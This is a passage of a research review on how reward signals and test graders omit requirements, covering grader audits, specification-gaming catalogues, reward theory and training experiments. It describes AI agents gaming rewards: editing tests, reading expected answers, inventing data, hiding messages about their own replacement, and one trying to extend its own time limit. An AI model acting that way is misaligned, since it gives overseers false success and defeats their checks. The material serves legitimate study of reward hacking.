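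The proportions are unreliable because the researchers chose which cases to describe, and a random sample of refuted attempts might look quite different. Five of the 20 cases, including three of the five security misses, come from a single task about web cookies. One of these could also count as an untested input, since the patch mishandled a domain name that ended in a dot.

#### Gaps within ordinary function

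The examples do show that rewards omit many functional requirements. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the music server Navidrome had to keep track of the image files for each album. Yao and colleagues list six required behaviours, including creating a database column, storing the file paths and rescanning the music library after the upgrade. All six are functional, but the tests checked only one, that the program collected the image file names when it read a folder. By the measure defined earlier, the omission rate is 5/6, or 83%.

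An agent's patch collected the names but never created the column needed to store them. Tests already in the repository failed on this patch, but the grader didn't run them. Running more of a project's existing tests could close some gaps in grading without requiring new ones, though it takes time and can fail good patches when an old test is unreliable.

The cookie task shows the difficulty with cross-cutting concerns on a small scale. The new cookie store had to work everywhere the library accepts cookies, but the tests only covered supplying it when a program sets up its connection. Nine of the 42 attempts that passed the tests failed when a program supplied the store for a single request instead.

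A test suite may also cover the exceptional cases and miss the normal one. Dan and colleagues found that the tests for one task involving a new cache checked only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

So rewards can leave out functional requirements as well as other kinds. Tests written for a pull request cover the behaviour that its developer thought worth checking, which can be a small part of the function. Functional requirements still get some coverage this way, and these audits can't show whether other kinds get less.

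### What the audits cannot find

TestJack can count a miss only if the task requires the behaviour, a test can detect its absence and the reference handles it correctly. Each condition excludes some kinds of requirement from the count.

TestJack's audit excludes most unstated requirements. Its second agent is instructed to reject tests for things the task doesn't request, such as a performance target or a validation rule, unless they follow naturally from what it does request. Without this rule, an auditor could refute almost anything by inventing new requirements. But with it, a patch that makes a program ten times slower may pass the audit if the task doesn't mention speed.

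If more than half of the models that passed a task usually skip an implied requirement, Yao and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompt and don't count it against the attempts. They found at least one such requirement in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. In one example, the instructions didn't specify whether a "following" flag should be on when automatic scrolling was off, and all 30 attempts disagreed with the reference.

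However, the same rule would hide a failure that most models share. If training had taught most models to skip an implied access check because no test rewarded doing it, the audit would classify the check as ambiguous and not count skipping it as a failure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway.

TestJack can refute an attempt only with a failing test, which excludes most maintainability problems. Its first agent grades each patch from A to F on maintainability, looking for problems such as duplicated code and misleading names, but a complaint without a failing test is recorded only as a note. Badly organised code that behaves correctly therefore doesn't count towards the 34.4%.

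Rajan's main check is also likely to miss rare failures, because it runs each patch once on each of at most 12 inputs. If a fault appears at random in one run out of 10,000, the check has about a 0.1% chance of detecting it.

An audit that relies on the reference also can't detect a weakness that the project's own developers share with the agent. If the reference lets one customer read another's order history, a correct test for access control fails on it, and the auditor discards the test.

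The hypothetical export feature shows how these limits could distort a count of omissions. Its tests omitted seven requirements, only one of them functional. Suppose the task description states only the functional requirements, and a patch violates all seven untested requirements. The audit can find that cancelled orders are not marked. It might also find the guessable link or the missing access rules, if the reviewer considers those requirements implied and most models meet them. It would almost certainly miss that the code is hard to extend and that one file in a million is truncated. The auditor could easily report only the functional omission.

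The fact that none of the 20 misses involved maintainability is therefore not evidence that rewards cover it. The audits also count flawed attempts or broken tasks rather than requirements, so they can't show what share of requirements rewards leave out.

Grading deliberately damaged copies of a known good answer comes closer to measuring that rate. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan introduced known errors into the reference's output, such as rescaled numbers, added noise and shuffled rows, and ran the grader again. In 35 tasks, the grader rejected every output that was clearly wrong by more than its stated precision. Four graders accepted outputs outside their stated precision, and one accepted a table in which every location had been replaced by a marker for "not a number".

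An auditor could do the same for other kinds of requirements by making a reference solution slower, removing an access check or duplicating its code, as long as the list of requirements to break doesn't come only from the task description.

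## What catalogues of specification gaming show

Auditors find missing requirements by examining graders, but agents also expose them when they score well in ways that plainly miss the point. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, and have collected examples for years. In each example, the score failed to enforce at least one requirement, so the collections are another place to look for a pattern in what reward signals leave out.

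### Two collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published the best-known list in April 2018. It combined several earlier lists, and anyone can submit new examples through a form. It began with 30 entries and had about 60 when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues described it in *Specification gaming* (2020). A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, and a fuller version with examples up to 2023 has about 70.

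The older entries give a short description, the researchers' names and a link to the original source. The fuller version splits the description into the intended goal, the behaviour, and the "misspecified goal", meaning what the score measured. It has no field for the missing requirement, so readers have to work that out by comparing the two goals.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes fewer cases in more detail. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and come from the scientists involved. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping groups: cases where the reward itself is flawed, and cases where the reward may be reasonable but the agent broke constraints on the environment that the designers had left implicit.

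The division depends partly on how researchers fixed the problem. In one StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to run outside the area where they had control, so that the game's competent built-in AI took over the battle. The researchers changed how the boundary worked, so the case counts as a weakness in the environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would count as a flawed reward. The division therefore doesn't show which kind of requirement was missing. Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and the two collections share several cases, so they are not independent evidence.

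### Fifteen cases by missing requirement

The 15 cases below come from one or both collections. In each case, someone who worked with the system reported what counted as success and what the system did. The cases cover games, machines, simulations and language models, with at most one per project, and are not a random sample. Several systems used evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best-scoring designs, or followed instructions, but all pursued a defined goal.

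Neither collection labels missing requirements, so the last two columns are this report's interpretation. Requirements about speed or wear count as non-functional. Of the rest, requirements to leave something alone count as side effects. A remaining requirement counts as a background assumption if the score would have measured the right thing with accurate readings and an environment that worked as the designers believed. All others count as functional.

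| Case | What counted as success | What the system did | Missing requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hitting targets along the course | Circled a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing | Finish the race | Functional |
| StarCraft shields | Damaging enemy units | Let enemy shields recover, then attacked again | Defeat the enemy | Functional |
| Minecraft crafting | An item appearing in the inventory | Used a glitch that displays items without making them | Make the item | Background assumption |
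| NetHack Oracle | Standing beside the Oracle's symbol | Hallucinated until a monster looked like the Oracle | Reach the real Oracle | Background assumption |
| Flipped block | Height of a red block's bottom face | Turned the block over | Put the red block on the blue one | Functional |
| Robot claw | A viewer's judgement that the claw held an object | Hovered between the camera and the object | Hold the object | Background assumption |
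| Moved table | A block reaching a target position | Moved the table under the block | Leave the table in place | Side effect |
| Fusion reactor | Keeping the plasma stable | Used magnetic coils meant for another purpose | Avoid straining the machine | Non-functional |
| Evolved radio | Producing a steady signal | Picked up radio waves from nearby computers | Generate the signal | Background assumption |
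| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden | Pushed ramps through a wall | Play within normal physics | Background assumption |
| Simulated *Doom* | A high score in a learned copy of the game | Moved so that monsters never fired | Succeed in the real game | Background assumption |
| Program repair | Output matching a target file | Deleted the target file and output nothing | Leave the target file alone | Side effect |
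| Wedding parties | Text that a model rated as positive | Steered every story to a wedding party | Continue the original story | Functional |
| Puzzle labels | Puzzles that a second model said needed varied skills | Added comments claiming skills the code didn't use | Use the skills claimed | Background assumption |
| AI Scientist | Completing its experiments | Tried to extend its own time limit | Finish within two hours | Non-functional |

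In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's agent scored about 20% more than human players while catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, according to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

When the reward depends on the height of the red block's bottom face, flipping the block can earn as much as stacking it. If both blocks have height h, placing the red block on the blue one raises its bottom face to h, and so does turning it upside down on the table. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

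Only the fusion reactor and the AI Scientist clearly involve non-functional requirements, and no case involves a rare-event guarantee. The reactor case is the closest to ordinary engineering. The agent kept the plasma stable, but the physicists asked the team not to use its strategy again because they feared that the strain would eventually break the machine. According to Dharna and colleagues, human engineers would have avoided the coils the agent had used without being told to. The team took those coils out of the agent's control and retrained it.

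The two side effects could reasonably count as cross-cutting, so they don't need a category of their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that designers who specify a task usually want it done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It adds that similar side effects are undesirable in very different tasks. For example, a robot shouldn't knock over furniture whether it is moving a box or cleaning a floor.

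### When an assumption fails

Background assumptions account for seven of the 15 cases. In the claw case, the viewers were judging the right thing, but the camera angle misled them, and extra visual cues about depth solved the problem. Almost any omission involves some assumption, including OpenAI's in the boat race. The boat race is not counted here because the game worked as intended and its score was accurate, so there was no fault to repair.

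Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators because designers of real systems can also make false assumptions. They describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designers had wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. The designer of a system that manages real traffic might likewise assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers may never state such assumptions, or even think of them.

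Besides being unstated, unchecked or inexpressible, a requirement can go missing in a fourth way. The reward may cover it only while some assumption holds, and the agent can make that assumption false. "Hold the object" is an ordinary functional requirement, and the reward did depend on it. If an auditor had made the claw drop the object in plain view, the rating would have fallen, and the auditor would have recorded the requirement as covered. The reward stopped covering it only when the claw blocked the view.

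Whether such an omission shows up also depends on the agent's ability. In the game *NetHack*, one agent's trick was to make itself hallucinate, which required it to hunt down a particular mold, kill it and eat it. Earlier algorithms tested on the same task had not found this trick. A reward can therefore seem to cover a requirement for years, until an agent is capable enough to earn the reward without meeting the requirement.

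### Preferences in the state of the world

Most requirements about side effects go unstated because the world already meets them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) relates this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI that arises because a full description of an action must cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. Rewards usually specify only what should change.

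One remedy is to penalise the agent for making unnecessary changes, but that also discourages changes people want. Shah and colleagues propose using the state of a place when a robot arrives as evidence of what people care about, because people have usually been acting there already.

In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room. The robot considers many preferences Alice might have and asks how likely each would have been to produce the room it sees:

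p(room | preferences) = sum of p(history | preferences) over all histories that end in this room

Suppose Alice has ten equally convenient routes and three would break the vase. The vase would almost certainly survive 20 walks if she cared about it, but the probability would be only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, if she didn't, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares. The room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on carpets, so the robot learns little about that preference.

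The algorithm finds the preferences that best explain how the room is arranged and adds them to the reward the designer specified. Shah and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds against two methods that penalise change. One world contained a vase and a toy train running round a track. An agent that lost points for any departure from the starting state broke the train at once, which kept the train in the same place. The algorithm left the train running and avoided the vase.

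In another environment, a train needed batteries, and one of the two batteries was already gone. The method inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and supplied the remaining battery even when the specified reward didn't include that goal. Both penalty methods counted using the battery as damage. But the new method also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because such a dislike would have left almost the same evidence.

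The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. With either penalty method, the robot avoided the vase. When Alice's starting position was unknown, the new method did account for the possibility that she had avoided the vase. The experiments also relied on a known model of how each world worked and a hand-written list of relevant features, both of which are rarely available in real settings.

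People also shape code repositories, so existing code can reveal a cross-cutting rule that the task description omits. If 40 functions check a user's rights before opening customer records, an agent can reasonably infer that the 41st should too. But existing code also contains habits nobody wants to keep, and it is less informative about rare failures. If the network has never dropped during an export, the absence of truncated files is no evidence that the developers care about preventing them.

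### Which omissions reach a catalogue

The table includes no rare-event guarantees or maintainability requirements, but their absence is weak evidence that rewards cover them. Krakovna's introduction to the list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Working but disorganised code is a suboptimal solution, so the list would normally exclude it however often agents produced it.

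Most of the systems also had no need for such requirements. For example, nobody has to maintain a boat's route around a lagoon. The forum post *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* points out that almost all the examples in such collections come from demonstrations or toy environments. One exception is the commercial game *Elite Dangerous*, where computer-controlled opponents began using extremely powerful weapons after a networking fault let them combine the properties of different weapons.

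Somebody must also notice the behaviour. The StarCraft team saw rewards rising and thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. Failed attempts are even easier to miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, first looked for reward hacking among suspiciously high scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that further inspection by hand found far more examples, because many attempts had failed. A code change that causes one failure in a million runs would be even harder to notice.

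No catalogue records how many experiments its entries were drawn from, so sixty entries could come from 600 experiments or from 600,000. Nobody has listed the requirements that the same rewards covered successfully, either. The proportions in the table therefore can't serve as omission rates. A catalogue can still prove that some system exploited a particular omission. Fifteen such cases are enough to show that designers sometimes omit the main purpose of a task from the reward, as the audits of coding environments also found.

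An agent can behave badly even when its reward leaves out no requirement. DeepMind (2022) keeps a separate list of goal misgeneralisation examples, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. To establish that an omission caused a behaviour, researchers have to vary the reward deliberately, as Pan and colleagues have done.

### How often models exploit a gap

Researchers can at least count attempts at specification gaming by building tasks with a known gap in the scoring. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings for models trained to reason at length before answering. They counted an action as specification gaming if it scored highly but developers or users would not want it.

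- **Data entry:** One task file is empty, and the grader checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. A model games the task by inventing an answer without reporting the problem.
- **Programming (an easy and a hard version):** One of the tests expects a wrong output. A model games the task by passing every test, including that one.
- **Sales:** The valid sales fall short of a quota. A model games the task by recording invalid ones to reach it.
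- **Customer service:** The model should give every customer a link for rating its performance. The measure is how much more often it withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one.
- **Email:** The model decides which messages its user should read. The measure is how much more often it hides a suggestion to replace the email assistant than a similar suggestion about another product.
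- **Multiple choice (two versions):** The model chooses between a correct or acceptable answer and a worse one that it knows will score higher.

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The rates measure how readily models exploit eight gaps the researchers chose, not how often real rewards contain such gaps. None of the settings tests maintainability or rare failures.

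Adding the missing requirement to the prompt, by telling models exactly which exploit to avoid, lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers rarely know all the possible exploits in advance, so they could not write such precise warnings for real work.

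Another remedy was to give models an acceptable way out of an impossible task. In data entry, permission to skip the task cut the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Across the programming settings, a similar option greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but left the other models' gaming unchanged or slightly higher.

More reasoning slightly raised the overall rate of specification gaming. All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed the specification more often at high effort, though the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The effect varied by task, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a large amount.

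The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed the specification more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the earlier model's. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings, which here include data entry, and 43% in the others. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, an earlier study of chess-playing models, reports a similar contrast. Reasoning models such as o1-preview often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

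Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models struggled to get far enough in complicated settings, such as data entry, to exploit them. The larger rise in coding is consistent with all these models having trained on coding problems with automatic checks. But the researchers could not determine whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had encouraged a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

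## What training does to a requirement the reward omits

A reward can omit a requirement without causing harm. If an agent already checks users' access rights and the check doesn't lower its reward, training on tests that ignore access rights gives it no incentive to stop checking. Theorists have identified conditions under which training leads an agent to sacrifice an omitted requirement, and several teams have changed a reward, retrained and compared the results.

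### When omitted qualities fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of qualities that people care about, such as a program's speed, security and clarity. People want more of every quality, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The reward depends on only some of the qualities and rises whenever any of those does. The agent keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can go. Theorem 1 proves that if this process settles on a final state s*, then

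s*ₖ = bₖ

for every quality k that the reward omits, where bₖ is the lowest value that quality can take.

An omitted quality must be at its minimum in the final state, because otherwise the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded quality. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

Suppose an agent splits 10 units of effort between features, x, and security, y. Its reward is x, but the true value of its work is √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less value than the one before.

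| Features (also the reward) | Security | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts at the top of the table, training first raises the true value, so anyone who checks the work halfway through will think the reward is good. The true value then falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from the last unit of effort, so training that stops a little early does much less damage.

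Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, since people might care very little about the omitted quality. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value can fall below any level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. In the table, security can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommendation website with four goals: advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and community well-being. Whichever two goals they rewarded, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

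Real training often violates the theorem's assumptions. A secure function call may be no longer than an insecure one, and then dropping security saves no effort. A pass/fail reward stops rising once every test passes, so saving effort after that does not increase the reward unless it also favours short or quick attempts. Training also usually ends well before the reward reaches its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the agent hold every omitted quality at its starting level, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those qualities. The other is to revise the reward as training proceeds, always rewarding the qualities that people would most value having a little more of. In the example, designers would reward features until x reached 5 and then stop. This second remedy works only if the agent wastes no resources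 and changes things slowly enough for people to respond.

### When an omitted requirement gains

Economists have studied a similar problem in workers' pay. A job often includes several tasks, and a bonus for one can draw effort away from the others. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this problem to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

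A simple version has two tasks. The agent puts effort a into the rewarded task and effort b into the unrewarded one, and its payoff is

βa + κb − ½(a² + b²) − γab

Here β is the strength of the reward, and κ is what the agent gains from the second task even though nobody rewards it. The squared terms make each kind of effort harder as it increases. Effort on one task makes the other harder if γ is positive and easier if γ is negative.

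At the best choice, a little more of either effort changes nothing, which gives β = a + γb and κ = b + γa. Solving for b gives

b = (κ − γβ) ÷ (1 − γ²)

as long as both efforts are positive and γ lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, doubling the reward for the first task changes effort on the second as follows:

| How the tasks interact | b when β = 0.5 | b when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0 |
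| They don't interact (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Rewarding one requirement therefore makes an omitted one less likely to be met if the two compete, and more likely if meeting one helps meet the other. When they compete, a stronger reward does more harm, so an employer might prefer a weak bonus or none.

For a language model, κ could stand for habits from other training, such as writing input checks because most of the code it learned from had them. This analogy is this report's and not part of the economic model. It is imperfect because κ is fixed in the formula, while reinforcement learning can change a model's habits.

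The same requirement can compete with the reward in one task and help earn it in another. Clear code may help an agent pass the tests on a long task, because the agent has to reread what it wrote, but on a ten-line fix, tidying up is just extra work.

### Why dropping a term is rarely safe

A designer might accept an incomplete reward if earning more of it could never make the work worse overall. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a reward unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and show that such rewards are rare.

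Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is safe, because each point of reward is a clean room and the kitchen can offset only one. As a rough guide, an omission is safe if everything the reward leaves out matters less in total than any single thing it includes.

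Even this safety depends on the robot cleaning each room either every day or never. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day. Its reward and true value both average 1. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten, so its reward averages 0.9 and its true value averages 1.9. Training that raises the average reward from 0.9 to 1 could therefore replace the better robot with the worse one.

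Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose actions with any probability, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds even when only policies that earn a nearly perfect reward are considered.

Unhackability is a strict standard, because a single misranked pair of policies violates it. The proof doesn't show that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking", so experiments are needed to find out how often training does harm.

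### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported an early set of experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. They sorted the flaws into three types.

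| Type of flaw | Meaning | Rewards | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right terms with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The right measure over too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent became large enough. One traffic reward used the average speed of all cars instead of the average journey time. Small agents let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic kept its speed and the average rose, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress.

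Two of the rewards classed as ontological leave out a requirement. The COVID reward included health and the economy but not political backlash. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection, which kept hospital use low but could have provoked unrest. The insulin reward included medical risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger agents lowered the risk by using more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

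The insulin result depends on which patient's requirements are considered. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might well prefer the larger agent.

In *Riverraid*, one flawed reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and avoid shooting, while the true reward was the game's score, which includes points for destroying enemies. The score still rose because larger agents survived longer and collected points at checkpoints. Here, pursuing the rewarded goal also advanced an unrewarded one. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

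Longer training could also cause harm that larger models did not. Pan and colleagues list as harmless a *Riverraid* reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training on it first raised and then lowered the true reward. A good match between the training reward and the true reward early in training offered little protection, since the two were positively correlated at that stage in most of the cases where the agent ended up exploiting the difference.

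These experiments showed that omissions can cause real losses. But the researchers designed the flaws themselves, so the proportion of harmful rewards, five out of nine, is not an estimate of how often ordinary omissions do damage.

### Training on weak tests

Rajan's audit of training environments called for training on faulty tasks and on repaired versions, then comparing the results. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with tests that programmers already use. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python problems, basing the reward on either the original tests, about three per problem, or a newer set of about 105 per problem. Zhang ran the training five times with each set of tests and fixed the main analysis in advance, including a rule that a loss below 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

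On 292 new problems, the model trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. For two other small models, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point limit. The weak tests did inflate the reward during training, by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the first model's attempts that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found real bugs in 48% of them. Many of the others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits.

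Training therefore rewarded a lot of wrong code but had little effect on what the model could do. This is partly because correct programs usually pass both sets of tests, so rewarding a pass on the weak tests also encourages most of the behaviour that only the stronger tests check. Both versions of the first model improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems of the same type, measured by the stronger tests.

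Writing a wrong program also wasn't an easier way to earn the reward. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the models had made most of the same mistakes before training. In the largest recurring case, the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were all different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow, even when Zhang trained two of the models for twice as long. For one of those two, though, the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

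An effect of 0.75 points, about a third of what the first model gained from training, is still possible. Results were also inconsistent on the new problems with the weakest original tests, where the stronger tests produced a model that was 1.6 points better in one model family and 1.4 points worse in another. All of these results come from short problems and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

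Systematic errors in a reward can do more damage than random ones. Zhang cites two experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the reward. Plesner and colleagues randomly changed up to 15% of the verdicts to wrong ones and saw little loss in performance, since random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic grader systematically accept wrong answers. Training then stalled or collapsed, and the outcome depended more on the pattern of the errors than on how common they were.

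### Repairing graders during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, found a far larger effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 code repositories whose graders had known weaknesses. In some, the agent could edit the tests, while in others it could read the expected answers from a file or write an object that counted as equal to anything it was compared with.

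Their method repairs a grader after an agent exploits it:

1. Automatic checks look for suspicious behaviour in attempts that passed, such as edits to the tests or results that change in a clean copy of the repository.
2. The attempt keeps its reward, which gives the agent no immediate reason to hide what it did.
3. A larger model writes a repair for the environment.
4. The repair takes effect only if the task stays the same, the exploit now fails and known good solutions still pass.
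5. The system tries the same repair on similar repositories.

| | Before training | Trained without repairs | Trained with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed wrongly during training | – | 36.9% | 0.06% |
| Attempts that passed wrongly on new tasks | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| New tasks truly solved in at least one of eight attempts | 24.2% | 21.7% | 46.7% |

The new tasks had unrepaired graders, so the agent trained with repairs could have exploited them but didn't. Eleven original repairs, copied to other repositories, were enough to cover all 256.

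The study's 20 training runs are spread over many conditions, so the 36.9% and 0.06% apparently come from one run each. The contrast is still convincing because all the variants that repaired graders from the start of training kept the average rate of wrong passes below 0.4%, even when repairs took effect 50 steps late.

The omission did harm mostly by preventing learning. In the unrepaired environments, the agent ended training slightly worse at solving new tasks than it began, while training in the repaired environments nearly doubled its success. Exploits also spread 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. When an agent seldom finds a legitimate solution, an exploit is often the only attempt in its group that earns a reward.

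One run suggests that the starting model's habits give an omitted requirement only limited protection. Lu and colleagues added a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should work like a higher κ. The surge in exploits came at step 83 instead of step 72, but by the last ten steps about two-thirds of attempts were exploits with or without the penalty.

Fixing the reward late also failed to stop the agent from exploiting graders on new tasks. In another run, repairs to the reward began when the agent already exploited most of its graders. Wrong passes on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the agent still exploited the graders in 86% of its attempts on new, unrepaired tasks.

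#### Weak tests again

Lu and colleagues also trained on 32 repositories with no answer files to read and no tests to edit, whose only weakness was having just two or three tests per task. In one task, the tests covered only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the right answer is 1. The agent wrote a formula that returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, including 15, for which 1 is wrong. Adding tests during training cut the rate of wrong passes from 22.3% to 2.1%.

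This is closer to Zhang's experiment, and the two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues count any wrong program that passes the visible checks as reward hacking, so some of the 22.3% may be ordinary mistakes like those Zhang found. Zhang mainly measured how well the model did on new problems, which the figures for these 32 tasks don't cover.

### Adding a security reward

The experiments on tests vary how well a reward covers correct function. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, varied whether it covers security. Their system, SecCoderX, runs no tests in training. One model judges whether the code contains a given type of vulnerability, and other terms compare the code with what the agent would have written before training:

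reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 for a properly formatted answer. The security score is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the code is about as long as the original and −2 if it is far shorter or longer. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the structure of the two programs.

A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An insecure program of normal length scores 2. An empty program contains no vulnerabilities but scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the agent can't get a high score by deleting all the code.

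Wu and colleagues then removed terms one at a time and retrained. These are the average scores for a model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of security-related tasks:

| Reward | Secure code | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| All terms | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Without the security term | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| Without the similarity term | 56.0% | 50.8% |

Security and function trade off here, since removing the reward term that protects one improved the other. Security barely changed from its level before training when the reward omitted it, but function fell by 6.5 points when the reward kept security and dropped similarity, the term that protects function. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, and a language model judged function on one of the two sets.

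Training on the full reward did no obvious harm to ordinary programming, which the reward didn't measure. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 79.9% to 82.7% on one standard problem set and from 65.0% to 67.5% on another. These results don't cover speed or readability.

A security term in the reward also can't steer training if every attempt passes the check. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave security 40% of the reward and measured it with Bandit, a tool that scans Python for risky code. In their test on 20 problems, Bandit found nothing wrong with any model's programs, so every program got full marks for security. A rougher count of risky patterns, which was not in the reward, rose for the most successful model. Sijwali and Saha attribute this to longer and more varied programs, but the test is too small to be conclusive.

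### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in whether breaking the omitted requirement made the reward easier to get. In the repositories with exploitable graders, copying an answer earned full marks, while the starting model solved new tasks honestly in only about 9% of attempts. In Zhang's problems, a wrong program took about as much work as a correct one. Training can reward wrong code in both settings, but the agent gains by giving up on the task only in the first.

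What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. Lu and colleagues first trained their model on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed an agent exploiting a grader. The model did not exploit graders on new tasks before reinforcement learning began, but it had already seen how to do so. The 36.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a model trained without those 3,000 examples would behave. Zhang looked for signs of deliberate exploits in the wrongly rewarded programs and found none.

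The agents' ability probably explains some of the difference too. Pan and colleagues found that harm often appeared only once an agent was large enough, and Zhang's models were very small by current standards. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes on those problems but might find tricks that a small one can't.

The security experiment suggests a milder outcome than Theorem 1, because security did not improve when the reward omitted it, but it did not fall to its minimum either. The run was short, though, and little in the rest of the reward favored insecure code. If insecure code passed more tests or took fewer steps, the same omission could do more harm.

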